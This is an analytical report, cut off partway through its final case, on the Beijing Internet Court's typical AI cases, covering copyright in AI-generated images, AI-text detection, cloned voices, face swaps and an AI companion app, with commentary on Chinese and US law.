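# The Beijing Internet Court's typical cases and reports on AI disputes

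## What the court published and what force it has

The Beijing Internet Court is a first-instance court that hears disputes arising online. It opened in September 2018, and China has two other internet courts, in Hangzhou and Guangzhou. Like other Chinese courts, it publishes short accounts of selected judgments, called typical cases, and it occasionally reports on its caseload. On 10 September 2025 it released eight typical cases on artificial intelligence. Two concern copyright. Li v. Liu is about an image that a user generated with the model Stable Diffusion, and the digital-human case is about the design of two virtual characters. Five concern people whose voice, face or identity someone else used: Yin (a voice actor's cloned voice), the book-promotion case (a celebrity's cloned voice), Liao (face-swap templates), Cheng v. Sun (degrading images) and He (an AI companion that users modelled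 on a public figure). The eighth case, Tang, concerns a user's challenge to a platform that had flagged a post as AI-written.

China had no dedicated AI statute when the court decided these cases. It still had none in September 2026, when the Supreme People's Court issued the 2026 Opinions, 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. The top court acknowledged the gap in its announcement (最高人民法院, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). Judges have had to work from general laws such as the Civil Code and the Copyright Law. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the growing number of cases had strengthened calls for a comprehensive legal framework. Until there is one, published rulings from a specialist court are among the few concrete sources company lawyers can consult.

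### The court and its jurisdiction

The court is specialised, but it is at the lowest level of the court system. It hears cases from across Beijing that would otherwise go to an ordinary basic-level court. The losing side can appeal to an intermediate court or, for some subjects, to a specialised one.

Under rules from 2018, the internet courts handled eleven kinds of dispute, including online shopping, online loans, domain names, copyright and infringement of personal rights on the internet. New rules that took effect on 1 November 2025 gave them disputes over data ownership, privacy, virtual property and online unfair competition, according to China Daily's *New regulation adjusts jurisdiction of internet courts* (2025). A later profile of the Beijing court in 人民法院报, the top court's newspaper, *以“首善担当”回应“国之大者* (2026), mentions only these additions, so a reader would conclude that the court's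 remit had simply grown.

The court's jurisdiction also shrank. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction* (2025) translates the rules in full and lists the disputes removed: copyright in works published or infringed online, online loan contracts, liability for defective products bought on e-commerce platforms, and "traditional" online infringement, which covers reputation and general personality rights. Ordinary basic-level courts now hear those cases. The top court said the change would let internet courts concentrate on new, complex and rule-making disputes while other courts take the routine ones, as 张 (2025) reported for the state broadcaster in *最高人民法院:调整完善互联网法院案件管辖范围*. China IP Law Update guessed that the top court may now regard the copyright questions as settled.

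Under the new list, Liao (personal information) and Tang (an online service contract) would still start at the Beijing Internet Court, but Li v. Liu and the digital-human case would not. The other four cases rest on likeness, voice, reputation or general personality rights, and they probably would not either, unless the claimant also pleaded personal information rights, as Liao did. With the Supreme People's Court's approval, a high court may assign an internet court other specific types of online case. Cases already on the docket in November 2025 also stayed where they were. Still, the court can expect to hear few more cases like Li v. Liu. Its president, Jiang Ying, has said that it will aim for benchmark judgments on data rights, AI and the governance of algorithms. Of these, data and algorithms are where the new rules leave it the most jurisdiction.

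### Typical cases, guiding cases and law

The court's own text of the September 2025 release is 北京互联网法院's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025) ("Typical Cases Involving Artificial Intelligence"). Each entry gives the facts, then the ruling with a condensed version of the court's reasons, then a passage headed "typical significance", where the court states the rule it wants readers to take away. That passage is partly advocacy. In the entry for Li v. Liu, the court calls its own judgment direction-setting and lists the honours the case has received, including being named one of ten influential events in China's digital economy in 2024.

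The court selected the cases in this release itself, and the document begins with the first case without explaining how they were chosen. By contrast, for *科技法治典型案例集*, a Beijing collection on technology and law, a municipal Communist Party office (中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室) gathered material from the city's high court, prosecutors, regulators, arbitrators and lawyers' association, and experts then chose 46 cases.

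A typical case binds only the parties to the original judgment. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*, which translates the eight cases, describes typical cases as educational examples that help to unify interpretation and guide lower courts. Lower courts in a common-law system must follow a higher court's rulings on points of law, but China's primary source of law is its codified statutes. A judge in Shanghai who refuses copyright in an AI-generated image therefore commits no legal error merely by departing from Li v. Liu.

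Guiding cases rank higher than typical cases. The Supreme People's Court formally designates them and expects other courts to refer to them in similar disputes. CMS's *China’s Supreme Court releases six Guiding Cases on data rights* describes the forty-seventh batch, released in August 2025, which dealt with issues such as personal information, control of online accounts and unfair competition in the use of data. The Beijing Internet Court does not list any of its eight typical cases as a guiding case.

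Two of the cases, Yin and He, carry more than local authority. The Supreme People's Court twice chose Yin as a typical case, in a set marking five years of the Civil Code and in a set on the use of information technology to violate personality rights. It also chose He for a collection on personality rights, and the Beijing courts made He a reference case for the city. China IP Law Update warns that the others "may have limited authority", though it adds that a court in the capital may count for more than its rank suggests. That seems right, since a judge elsewhere can rely on the top court's endorsement in a case about a cloned voice, but has only the Beijing court's own summary in a case about a face-swap template.

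### The releases and the numbers in them

Three releases up to September 2025 bear on AI, and they differ in kind.

The earliest of these publications is a casebook, the Beijing Internet Court's *Top Ten Typical Cases in Five Categories*, which covers September 2018 to September 2023. It contains fifty cases, ten each on digital copyright, digital consumption, platform governance, data and algorithms, and online rights and interests. AI appears under data and algorithms. One entry there is the AI companion case, He. Another, with a title to the effect that content generated by computer software is not a work, corresponds to Beijing Feilin Law Firm v. Baidu, decided on 25 April 2019. The journal note *Beijing Internet Court denies copyright to works created solely by artificial intelligence* (2019) records that ruling, which the 2025 set omits.

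In October 2024 the court presented figures on personal information cases. China Daily reported 113 such lawsuits since October 2023, or about nine a month, compared with 58 from 2018 to 2023, or about one a month. More than 84 percent of the recent cases involved internet companies, especially in e-commerce, social media and finance. Zhao Ruigang, a vice-president of the court, said that most claimants sued after finding that a platform had collected, shared or leaked their data without consent. Only some of these disputes involve AI. Officials said AI disputes were increasingly prominent among them and gave Liao as the example, but did not say how many there were.

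The court's September 2025 release consisted of a press conference and an accompanying case document. According to *人工智能月刊* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm 植德律师事务所, the court covered the features of AI cases, the difficulties in trying them, its approach, the eight cases, and its recommendations. The release was not a white paper, which is what Chinese courts call a long published study of a class of disputes, and there is no known white paper on AI from this court.

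There is also no count of the court's AI cases. China Daily's *AI-related court cases surge in Beijing* (2025) gives a total of more than 245,000 concluded cases since 2018, but that includes disputes over online purchases and does not measure AI litigation. The court had 171 personal information lawsuits in its first six years, well under one in a thousand of its cases, which suggests that a much-discussed category can be small. A year later, the profile in 人民法院报 gave numbers for older people's consumer disputes (over a thousand, growing by 23.5 percent a year on average) and for cases involving minors (more than 2,600 since May 2021), but still none for AI. AI cases are probably increasing, since several officials describe growth and new kinds of dispute keep appearing, but the size of the increase is unknown.

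Specialists also already knew much of the September 2025 material. The He case was in the casebook, the court had decided Liao in June 2024 and described it that October, and Yin dated from April 2024. The release collected these rulings and restated each one as a rule.

### What the court asked of developers, platforms and users

Zhao Changxin, another vice-president, gave the main remarks at the press conference. He said AI cases were growing fast and had spread beyond the internet industry into culture, entertainment, finance and advertising. MLex's *Beijing Internet Court flags China's AI legal challenges, outlines approach* (2025) adds that most were copyright, online liability or service contract disputes. Zhao named AI hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact) and problems with algorithms among the new legal risks. Of the eight cases, Tang is a dispute about an algorithm,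 but none centres on a hallucination.

He wanted judges to balance innovation against social ethics, and he put personal dignity and rights first, with Yin as his example. The order matters because the two aims can conflict. A loose consent rule benefits a company that can build a voice product from a single recording, but it harms the speaker. The choice of cases fits this priority, since five of the eight were brought by people over their own voice, face or identity.

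He said that users should learn more about the law and that developers should make sure their data come from lawful sources. He gave the same advice about data for what China Daily calls "the foundational modes of origin", presumably a garbled rendering of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. Service providers that find illegal content should promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct whatever produced it. According to China Daily's *Judges call for joint oversight of AI expansion* (2025), he also proposed closer cooperation with regulators, suggesting that courts pass on the problems they meet in AI cases to the authorities for cyberspace, public security, market regulation and intellectual property, so that together they can draw clearer lines between the duties of developers, providers and users.

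These recommendations come from a court official, Zhao, and create no duties of their own, though a developer who ignores the advice about data sources may well violate the Civil Code or the law on personal information. They are more useful as a sign of how this court is likely to see a defendant.

### What eight chosen cases can show

Every claimant in the set won at least part of their case. The table is based on the court's text, and "none stated" means that no failed claim appears in the summary.

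| Case | Subject | Limit on the claimant's win | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li v. Liu | Generated image | None stated | None |
| Yin | Cloned voice of a voice actor | Three of five defendants owed no damages | None |
| Book-promotion case | Cloned celebrity voice | Court dismissed some claims | None |
| Liao | Face-swap templates | Likeness claim failed | None |
| Tang | AI-text detection | None stated | Platform appealed, then withdrew |
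| Cheng v. Sun | Degrading images | Economic loss claimed, no award mentioned | None |
| Digital-human case | Virtual characters | Hosting platform not liable | Seller appealed and lost |
| He | AI companion | None stated | Company appealed, then withdrew |

Claimants won all eight cases in the 2025 set, though some wins were only partial. Because the court chose the cases, these wins are weak evidence of a claimant's chances. The court's older casebook includes defeats. Its first entry is a copyright suit over a thirteen-second video in which the court dismissed every claim, and its section on algorithms includes a dating platform that avoided liability after its fraud filter misjudged a user. A company can learn from the 2025 set what kinds of conduct have led to liability, but not how often such claims fail or what an AI case looks like when the defendant wins outright.

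A higher court reviewed only the judgment in the digital-human case, which it upheld. The appellant was the individual who had sold the character models, so the appeal probably did not address the finding that the platform was not liable. Five other judgments took effect because nobody appealed, and two more because the appellant gave up the appeal. No appeal court has therefore tested the first-instance reasoning in the rulings on generated images, cloned voices and swapped faces.

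The lack of appeals may mean that some defendants accepted the rulings, but the low stakes explain it equally well. The two companies that had to pay in Yin owed 250,000 yuan, about $35,000, and Tang concerned a post of about two hundred characters and a one-day ban. Few companies would fight hard over that unless the rule itself worried them more than the payment. The top court's selection of Yin and He for a collection does lend those rulings support, but selecting a case does not involve hearing the losing side argue that the judge was wrong.

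Another complaint is that curated summaries take the place of full judgments. The court's document omits case numbers, judgment dates and sums of money; the figure for Yin comes from China Daily's account of the press conference. In Yin, the court found three companies free of fault but ordered one of them to apologise in writing, and the summary doesn't explain why. China Daily missed this and reported that the three were not liable. In Liao, the claimant sought compensation for economic and emotional losses, but the Chinese text awards emotional loss and "emotional solace money", which are the same thing. This looks like a slip, but only the judgment could confirm it. China Daily had called the award a fine in October 2024.

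How much this matters depends on how many full judgments Chinese courts still put online, which the official caseload figures don't show. Courts nationwide accepted 37.486 million trial and enforcement cases in 2025 and concluded 36.2 million, according to the annual work report of the Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院, 2026). Many of those cases would never produce a judgment to publish. At the Beijing Internet Court, for example, more than 80 percent of cases involving minors end in mediation. The claim that curation is displacing open access is plausible, but measuring it would require a current count of published judgments and some idea of how many were fit to publish.

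Curation is still useful. Few readers could find the eight rulings that matter among 245,000 concluded cases, and a one-paragraph statement of the rule shows them which part of a long judgment the court considers important. Anonymous summaries also protect people such as the claimant in Cheng v. Sun, who sued over sexualised pictures and would probably not want the details to circulate under her name. The law firm 植德律师事务所 welcomed the release because companies could build internal controls around it, and listed the legality of training data first among the questions on which the cases could guide them. Yin and Liao are relevant to the use of a person's recordings or facial data without consent, but none of the eight cases decides whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted works.

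## Copyright in AI-generated images and proof of who made the content

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court held that a person who generates an image with AI can be its author and own the copyright. The full judgment, dated 27 November 2023, records every setting the claimant used, and those details matter to the argument over whether the court was right.

### How Li made the image

In February 2023 Li used Stable Diffusion to make a photographic close-up of a young woman at dusk. Stable Diffusion is a free model that turns random visual noise into a picture matching a text description. Li downloaded a ready-made software package and added two models that other people had shared online, one for realistic Asian faces and a smaller add-on for women in traditional Chinese dress.

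His prompts described the medium (a colour photo), the subject (a "Japan idol", with details of skin, eyes and braids), the outdoor setting, the evening light and a film-like finish. He also entered negative prompts, which list things the model should avoid. Li wrote the first few of these himself, ruling out paintings, cartoons and 3D renders, and copied all the rest from a forum. He then set the technical parameters, including the seed, a number that fixes the starting noise. Four images followed:

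1. The first came from these initial settings, with the seed at 2692150200.
2. For the second, Li changed the weight of the add-on model to 0.75.
3. For the third, he lowered the seed by one.
4. For the fourth, he added prompts about mood, pose, gaze and quality. This is the image in the lawsuit.

Li posted the picture on the social platform Xiaohongshu with the tag "AI illustration". Days later Liu used it to illustrate her own poem on another platform, without the watermark that carried Li's user number. Liu told the court she had found the picture online and could not remember whether she had removed a watermark.

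### Why the court made him the author

Chinese copyright law protects intellectual achievements in literature, art or science that are original and take some definite form. The picture looked like any photograph or painting, so the court mainly had to consider whether it was original and an intellectual achievement. The court found that Li had provided enough intellectual input by designing the figure, choosing and ordering the prompts, setting the parameters and picking the result.

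Originality requires independent work that shows the author's personal expression. It excludes "mechanical" work, where anyone who follows the same formula gets the same result. The court found that Li had determined the figure through prompts and the layout through parameters, and that his revisions showed aesthetic judgment, though it conceded that the model had "drawn" essentially all the lines and colours. Changing a prompt or parameter in the courtroom produced a different picture, so the judges inferred that different users would get different results.

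A change in the picture is weaker evidence of the user's expression than it seems, because changing the seed alone also changes the picture, and nobody expresses anything by choosing one ten-digit number over another. The prompts Li added at the end and his choice of the fourth image are better evidence. The court called for a case-by-case assessment, in which more distinctive and specific instructions count for more, and did not promise protection to every user.

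Under the Copyright Law, only people, companies and other organisations can be authors, so the model could not be one. The developer was not the author either, because it had built a tool but had neither intended to create this image nor determined its content, and its licence disclaimed rights in the output. The court therefore recognised Li as the author. It added that good faith and the public's right to know required him to disclose his use of AI prominently, and it accepted his tag as sufficient.

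The judgment confirms the reported award of 500 yuan, about $70, though Li had asked for 5,000. The law sets 500 yuan as the minimum when a court cannot calculate the loss, the infringer's profit or a licence fee. Liu had submitted online listings, one offering more than 12,000 AI pictures for 9.9 yuan, but the judges could not tell whether those pictures were comparable. Liu also had to post an apology for at least 24 hours because she had infringed Li's rights to attribution and online distribution.

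### The claimant without records

On 16 September 2025, six days after releasing the eight cases, the court announced a ruling against a creator. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* describes the dispute. Zhou had shared an AI-generated picture, "Cat Crystal Diamond Pendant", in a WeChat group while working with a Beijing technology company. Zhou later found the company using it in promotions and sued. The company replied that they had chosen the material and worked on the prompts together, and that Zhou could not prove originality.

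Zhou had no original generation records and offered re-creations made with the same software during the lawsuit. The court found that the re-creations only described the finished picture, using a function that generates descriptive words, and did not reproduce the original prompts. The re-creations were also not consistent or comparable with the original process, according to Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright in AI-generated works*. Zhou lost, and the appeal court upheld the decision.

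The ruling applies the test from Li v. Liu without changing it. Li's evidence also included a re-creation, a video made for the case, but he still had his prompts, settings and seed, and could retrace the steps that led to the disputed image. Liu offered no competing account of how the image was made, and the court relied more than once on the absence of contrary evidence. Zhou, by contrast, faced a former partner who claimed a share in the prompts.

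In practice, the ruling probably narrows the group of people who can benefit from Li v. Liu, since casual users have little reason to save failed attempts. The tone also changed. In 2023 the court stressed the need to encourage people to create with the newest tools. Commenting on Zhou's case, Judge Wang Yanjie said that generating content with AI takes significantly less intellectual effort than using a brush or drawing software, so courts must check more closely whether the user contributed anything original.

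### Do prompts make someone an author?

Early critics of Li v. Liu objected that the user does not control the picture. A commentary on ciplawyer.cn (2024) argued that a person without meaningful control over the output is not its creator. The technical basis for this view, as *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains, is that the same prompts and parameters can yield different pictures on different runs, so the picture a user accepts is one of many that the instructions allowed. A fixed seed, like Li's, answers part of this objection by making a result repeatable, but it does not let the user foresee what the picture will look like.

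The court relied on a comparison with photography. It reasoned that cameras also shifted labour from people to machines, yet a smartphone photo is still a work if it shows the photographer's original input. Zhang Jinping (2025), in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护*, rejects the comparison because a camera mechanically records what the photographer has in mind, while a generative model converts an idea into expression with some autonomy. Zhang would still protect an image if the user could prove with creation records that they controlled the process well enough for their original conception to be an effective cause of the final expression.

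Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2026), in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现*, also object to the court's policy argument. They see no need for copyright law to give the AI industry extra incentives and worry about discouraging traditional creators. They add that the machine weakens the causal link between a person's acts and the result, and that elaborate prompts do not necessarily restore it.

The court also addressed the objection that an AI user resembles a client who tells a painter what to draw, and who is usually not the author. The judges answered that a painter has a will and makes choices, whereas a model has no will or legal personality and so cannot be the author. This is the weakest step in the judgment, because ruling out the model does not make the user the author, and a picture may have no author at all. The same court had accepted this possibility in the 2019 Baidu case, when it held that a work must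 be created by a natural person, according to Akin's *Court Recognizes Copyright in AI-Generated Work* (2023).

A better reply is that authorship has never required control over every detail. A street photographer, for example, does not choose who walks into the frame. Ran and colleagues call the Chinese position a middle ground, in which the user must contribute individual expression but need not determine each element of the picture. The principle is defensible, but applying it to Li seems generous, because he made only three changes after the first image, one of them to the seed.

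### Other Chinese courts

Two courts in Jiangsu province reached opposite results in 2025 on copyright in AI-generated images. The Changshu People's Court upheld copyright in a picture of half a heart floating on water, completed by its reflection. The claimant had made it with the image generator Midjourney and refined it in Photoshop, according to SCL's *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (2025).

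The Zhangjiagang People's Court denied copyright protection to three pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs. Their creator had posted them with her Midjourney prompts, hoping to interest furniture makers. After licensing talks failed, the defendants generated similar designs from her prompts, revised them over several rounds and sold the chairs. She sued for 200,000 yuan and lost, both at trial and on appeal in Suzhou. The court noted that she had not documented any distinctive choices or modifications, and that she could not regenerate the pictures even with almost identical prompts.

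Lawyers at DLA Piper, writing on Technology's Legal Edge, argue that these rulings are consistent with Li v. Liu because the successful claimants revised their images, while the chair designer took the first output. They are right about the test the courts say they apply, but the failure to regenerate an image is more doubtful as evidence. Being able to regenerate a picture helps to show who made it but is little evidence of originality. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* points out that Midjourney users can set a seed and get nearly identical pictures from the same prompt. Saving the seed does not make a user more creative.

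By September 2026, practice had become stricter about evidence. According to the China chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), written by the law firm Haiwen & Partners, using basic descriptive prompts and accepting the output unmodified do not show enough human contribution. Chinese courts have also denied copyright in prompts that consist mainly of ideas and instructions. This is in tension with Li v. Liu, where similar instructions helped make the picture Li's own expression. The 2026 Opinions do not settle the question of copyrightability.

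### The American view

The US Copyright Office's January 2025 report used the commissioned-artist comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. American courts have held that a client who gives an artist detailed suggestions contributes only ideas, which copyright does not protect. According to Reed Smith's summary, the Office therefore considers that prompts alone give the user too little control to be the author. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* explains that the Office did not accept repeated prompting as grounds for copyright either, likening it to "sweat of the brow", a theory that effort alone earns copyright, which the US Supreme Court has rejected. Protection remains possible where, for example, a person's own work is perceptible in the output, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence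 Report* (2025).

The Office mentioned Li v. Liu in a brief overview of foreign law. According to Law360's *AI Art Needs Human Input For Copyrights, Gov't Report Says*, it noted that the Beijing court had found the image protectable and the AI user its author. The top court's newspaper, 人民法院报, later presented this mention as a sign of the judgment's worldwide impact. The mention shows that the Office knew of the case, but the Office would probably have rejected Li's claim under its own position on prompts.

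Quinn Emanuel nevertheless sees the two systems converging, because the Office later registered an AI image called "A Single Piece of American Cheese". The convergence is limited, because Li claimed a raw output. ArentFox Schiff's *Navigating the Intersection of AI and Copyright* explains that the Office protects a person's selection and arrangement of AI-generated material, but not the raw outputs.

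### Designed virtual figures

The digital-human case did not raise these doubts about authorship, because a production team had designed the two characters. The court held that the full figure of one and the head of the other were works of fine art, because they did not come directly from a real person and showed the team's aesthetic choices of line, colour and form. The ruling therefore does not strengthen a copyright claim by someone who generates a character from a prompt.

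The seller had worked for one of the companies that jointly produced the characters, and after leaving, offered models of them for sale on a website. The seller argued that the claimants owned only head models, while the models on sale were full-body and bore little resemblance to them. The judges compared faces, hair, ornaments, clothing and overall style, gave particular weight to the combination of original elements, and found substantial similarity. Offering the models online without permission infringed the owners' right to control online distribution. The Beijing collection on technology and law reports damages of 15,000 yuan, with 10,000 for one character and 5,000 for the other.

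The website's operator said that it screened uploads, blocked keywords, ran regular checks and acted on complaints. The court did not hold the operator liable, after considering the type of service, how far the operator had intervened in the content, whether it profited directly, how well known the characters were and how much attention the listings drew. One character had more than 4.4 million followers, which should make copying easier to spot, so the other factors presumably outweighed its fame. An operator that edits or promotes listings, or takes a share of each sale, might not get the same result.

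Ownership depended on contracts. The owner had commissioned a subsidiary, which hired outside firms under agreements assigning the rights to the owner. Without such terms, Chinese law gives the copyright in a commissioned work to whoever carried out the commission.

### Proving that a person wrote the text

Unlike Li, who admitted using AI and had to show that the picture was still his, Tang denied using it. Tang's post gave advice about taking a job and learning to drive during a free holiday. The platform's software classed the post as unlabelled AI content, and the platform hid it and imposed a one-day ban. Tang appealed to the platform without success, then sued for breach of contract.

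In its summary of the case, the court accepts much of the platform's position. Users must label AI content honestly, the platform's published labelling rules formed part of its contract with them, and the platform may use algorithms to enforce those rules. A user who disputes a finding should ordinarily also produce some initial evidence of human authorship, such as drafts or source files. But the court thought it unrealistic to expect drafts of a short answer that Tang had written on the spot. The platform controlled the detection tool and judged its results, so it had to prove or reasonably explain its finding.

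The platform's evidence was the algorithm's filing information, from the registration that Chinese regulators require for certain algorithms, and a human review. The court could not establish that the filing was related to the dispute, and registration would not explain why the tool flagged this particular post. In the human review, staff looked for very obvious signs of human emotion, a standard the court found unscientific and unpersuasive. A practical answer about driving lessons may contain no emotion, whoever wrote it. The platform had to restore the post and delete the violation record.

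The court asked for a "moderate" explanation of both the basis for the decision and its result, but did not list what the explanation must include. A score alone would probably not be enough, since it restates the result without giving the basis. The summary does not require a platform to publish its code.

The court's rulings on proof favoured the user in Tang's case but not in Zhou's. The rulings are consistent if the burden of proof falls on whoever has better access to the evidence. Zhou was best placed to have saved the prompts, and only the platform in Tang's case could explain its detector.

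### What to keep

A creator who wants copyright in an AI-generated image should save the prompts, the model and its version, the parameters and seed, the intermediate pictures and any later edits while making it. Judge Wang also mentioned sketches and records of selection. A short note on why the creator preferred one version to another would help, because a log of settings does not show the aesthetic choice behind them. The creator should also mark which prompts came from someone else, as Li had to do with his negative prompts, and agree in writing with any collaborator on who owns the result.

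Companies that run image generators can make it easier to prove who made an image by automatically storing prompts and successive versions, as Linklaters suggests. A platform that moderates AI-generated text needs to keep the version of the detector it used, the output for the post in question, the reviewer's reasons and the user's appeal. If it relies on a regulatory filing, it should be able to show that the filing covers that detector. Hosting sites should keep their complaint records and evidence of how they handled each listing. Writers who use no AI should keep drafts of anything longer than a quick reply, since the court excused Tang from producing drafts only because Tang wrote the post on the spot.

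## Cloned voices, swapped faces and AI companions

The other five cases are about people rather than works. Under China's Civil Code, a likeness is an external image that lets others identify a specific person, and with limited exceptions nobody may make, use or publish it without that person's consent. Article 1023 applies the same rules to the voice. A claimant therefore has to show that the picture or voice identifies them and that they did not agree to its use. The court then decides which of the companies involved are liable.

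### How Yin's voice reached an app

Yin, a voice actor, found her voice in other people's works on several well-known apps. She traced it to a text-to-speech product. SHINE's *Voice actor compensated US$34,000 in China's first AI infringement case* names the product as "Moxiaoxuan", a voice on the app "Moyingongfang".

A cultural media company had commissioned recordings from Yin and owned the copyright in them. It gave the audio to a software company under an agreement that allowed commercial use, copying and modification, according to the top court's account, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025). The software company cloned the voice from a single recording and sold the product on another company's cloud platform. A reseller ordered the product for the app's operator, which connected it to the app without changing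 the voice.

All five companies denied wrongdoing. According to CIPLawyer's *China’s first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld* (2024), the app's operator said it had lawfully obtained the voice from the software company, the software company said its material came from the media company, and the media company relied on its copyright.

The court held that copyright in the recordings did not include a right to let others clone the voice. This makes sense, because a clone can read out sentences that Yin never recorded or agreed to speak. The Civil Code similarly requires a photographer who owns the copyright in a portrait to get the sitter's consent before publishing it.

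The judges also had to decide whether the synthetic voice was still legally hers. Their test was whether the general public, or the public in the relevant field, could link it to a particular person by its timbre (the quality that distinguishes one voice from another), intonation and pronunciation style. Recognition may take repeated or prolonged listening. The court examined the AI voice during the hearing and found it highly consistent with Yin's. The software company had used only her voice to make it.

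| Company | Part in the chain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural media company | Supplied the recordings | Damages, jointly with the software company |
| Software company | Cloned the voice and sold it | Damages and a written apology |
| Cloud platform operator | Ran the platform where the product was on sale | No damages or apology |
| Reseller | Ordered the product for the app's operator | No damages or apology |
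| App operator | Offered the voice to users | Written apology only |

Yin had asked for 600,000 yuan, according to a case summary from the UN's intellectual property agency (WIPO, 2025). The court set her loss at 250,000 yuan after considering the circumstances of the infringement, the value of similar products and this product's play count.

According to the top court's account, the app operator had to apologise even though it was not at fault, because all five companies had infringed Yin's rights by using her voice without permission, and fault affected only the remedies. The operator had not known that the voice was unauthorised and had paid a reasonable price, so it could reasonably assume that the seller had permission. It therefore owed no damages, but it had still offered the cloned voice to the public. Yin had asked only this operator and the software company to apologise, and the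 court considered the apology proportionate to what they had done.

The companies had already withdrawn the products, so the court did not need to order them to stop. If a product is still on the market, a company that bought a cloned voice in good faith could lose the product it built around that voice. Its defence against damages would probably fail if it kept using the voice after the speaker complained, or if the price was implausibly low for a licensed voice.

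### A bookseller and its promoter

In 2024 the claimant in the book-promotion case, who was well known in education and parenting, found videos that combined footage of their public lectures with a cloned voice to advertise books on family education. The claimant sued the company whose online shop sold the books. Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, says the company synthesised the voice itself. But according to the Beijing Internet Court's text, a separate promoter published the video and advertised the shop's goods under a commission arrangement. The case matters because of this relationship between the company and the promoter.

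The court held the seller jointly liable because it and the promoter had worked together to promote the books and both earned money from it. The platform's rules also let the seller review and manage the promoter's videos. Since the videos relied heavily on the claimant's face and an imitation of their voice, the seller should have foreseen the risk and checked whether the claimant had given permission, but there was no evidence that it did. The court added that a seller in this position cannot escape liability by saying it cooperated passively or took no part in production.

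The seller had to make reasonable checks, though the court did not list them. In this case, asking the promoter for the claimant's written authorisation would probably have exposed the problem. A shop with thousands of promoters would find it harder to review every video, but it could start with videos where a well-known person seems to endorse its goods.

The app operator in Yin had also relied on someone else's work, but it owed no damages because nothing about the stock voice, called Moxiaoxuan, identified Yin as its source. Any viewer of the book videos, however, could see whose permission the seller needed.

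### Why Liao lost one claim and won the other

Liao made short videos in a traditional Chinese style and had a large following. A company turned a series of them into face-swap templates for its app, where paying members could unlock all the face-swapping functions. The templates replaced Liao's face with someone else's but kept the make-up, hairstyle, costume, movements, lighting and camera cuts.

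The likeness claim failed because the public would identify the person in the template as someone other than Liao. The court accepted that a likeness can extend beyond the face to a distinctive body part or a highly recognisable movement. The Beijing Internet Court's earlier casebook includes a case protecting identifiable pictures of body parts. But make-up, costume and lighting can be separated from a person, since another performer can wear the same dress under the same lights. Liao's followers might well have recognised the video, but that doesn't mean they would have believed Liao was the person in it.

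The personal information claim succeeded because of how the company had made the template, whereas the likeness claim depended on the software's output. The company had collected footage containing Liao's face, and the algorithm had blended features from a new photograph with some of the facial features and expressions in the original. The court treated this as collecting, using and analysing Liao's personal information without consent. HFG's *The distinction between Portrait Rights and Personal Rights* explains the split by the purposes of the two rights: one concerns control of an image, the other dignity, privacy and autonomy more broadly.

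The company argued that it had not processed Liao's information itself because a third party had supplied the face-swapping technology. Taylor Wessing (2024) describes two judgments of 20 June 2024 whose facts match Liao's case. In those judgments, the court held the app's operator responsible because it had decided how and to what extent the information would be processed, even though it had hired a supplier to carry out those decisions. The fact that the videos were public did not excuse the operator, because they carried a clear notice that paid software had no licence to use them.

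This theory of processing could be too broad. If running software over a recorded face always requires consent, a broadcaster would need a passer-by's consent even to blur their face. Chinese law avoids some absurd results by allowing certain processing without consent, including reasonable use of information that is already public. But a commercial app that ignored an express restriction had a weak case for relying on these exceptions.

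The ruling can also be read more narrowly. The template still drew on Liao's facial features and expressions, so the company was exploiting the data, whereas a broadcaster who blurs a face only hides it. The court mentioned both the collection and the blending but did not say whether collection alone would have been enough. On the broad reading, developers who train models on videos of people could be liable even if nothing their models produced resembled anyone in the footage.

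The court left claims over the creative work in the videos to whoever owned the rights in it. CMS's *Anonymised individual v Anonymised applet developer, 29 April 2024* (2026) describes a photographer in Shanghai who claimed copyright infringement after an app developer used 13 of the photographer's videos for face-swapping. The top court chose the infringement ruling as one of its typical intellectual property cases for 2024, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC’s 2024 Typical IP Cases Include AI Face-Swap Ruling* (2025). Copyright may be the simpler claim for a blogger who owns the footage, because it does not depend on whose face the public sees.

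### Images for a group and images for the victim

Cheng and Sun belonged to the same photography group on WeChat. Sun used AI software to turn Cheng's profile photo into an anime-style picture in revealing clothes and posted it to the group. Cheng objected repeatedly, but Sun carried on and sent her more pictures privately. These exposed her chest and distorted her body, giving her wooden legs and sometimes three arms.

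Although the picture in the group was a cartoon, members could recognise Cheng from the face shape, pose and styling, and from the surrounding conversation. The court found that Sun had infringed her right to her likeness, and also her right to reputation because the picture prompted vulgar comments about her.

The private pictures could not damage Cheng's reputation in the same way, since Sun had sent them only to her. The court instead relied on her general personality rights, which protect human dignity, and reasoned that the pictures were bound to humiliate her. The English summary *Beijing Internet Court Published Model AI-related Cases* (Davidson and Ng, 2026) covers only the group posting, but the finding on the private messages is more far-reaching, because it means that someone can be liable for a degrading AI image sent only to the victim. Sun had to apologise publicly and pay damages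 for emotional harm.

### When an app stops being a neutral host

The app in the He case was for keeping household accounts, but it also let users create an "AI companion" to chat with. Users chose the companion's name, picture and relationship to them, such as girlfriend, brother or mother. Many based their companion on the claimant, a public figure, and uploaded photographs for its profile.

The company sorted these companions by relationship and recommended them to other users. It also let users "train" the characters by submitting text, portraits and animated expressions. Some users helped review the submissions, which the software filtered and classified. During a chat, the companion could then send a picture of the claimant or a flirtatious line that suited the topic and the character.

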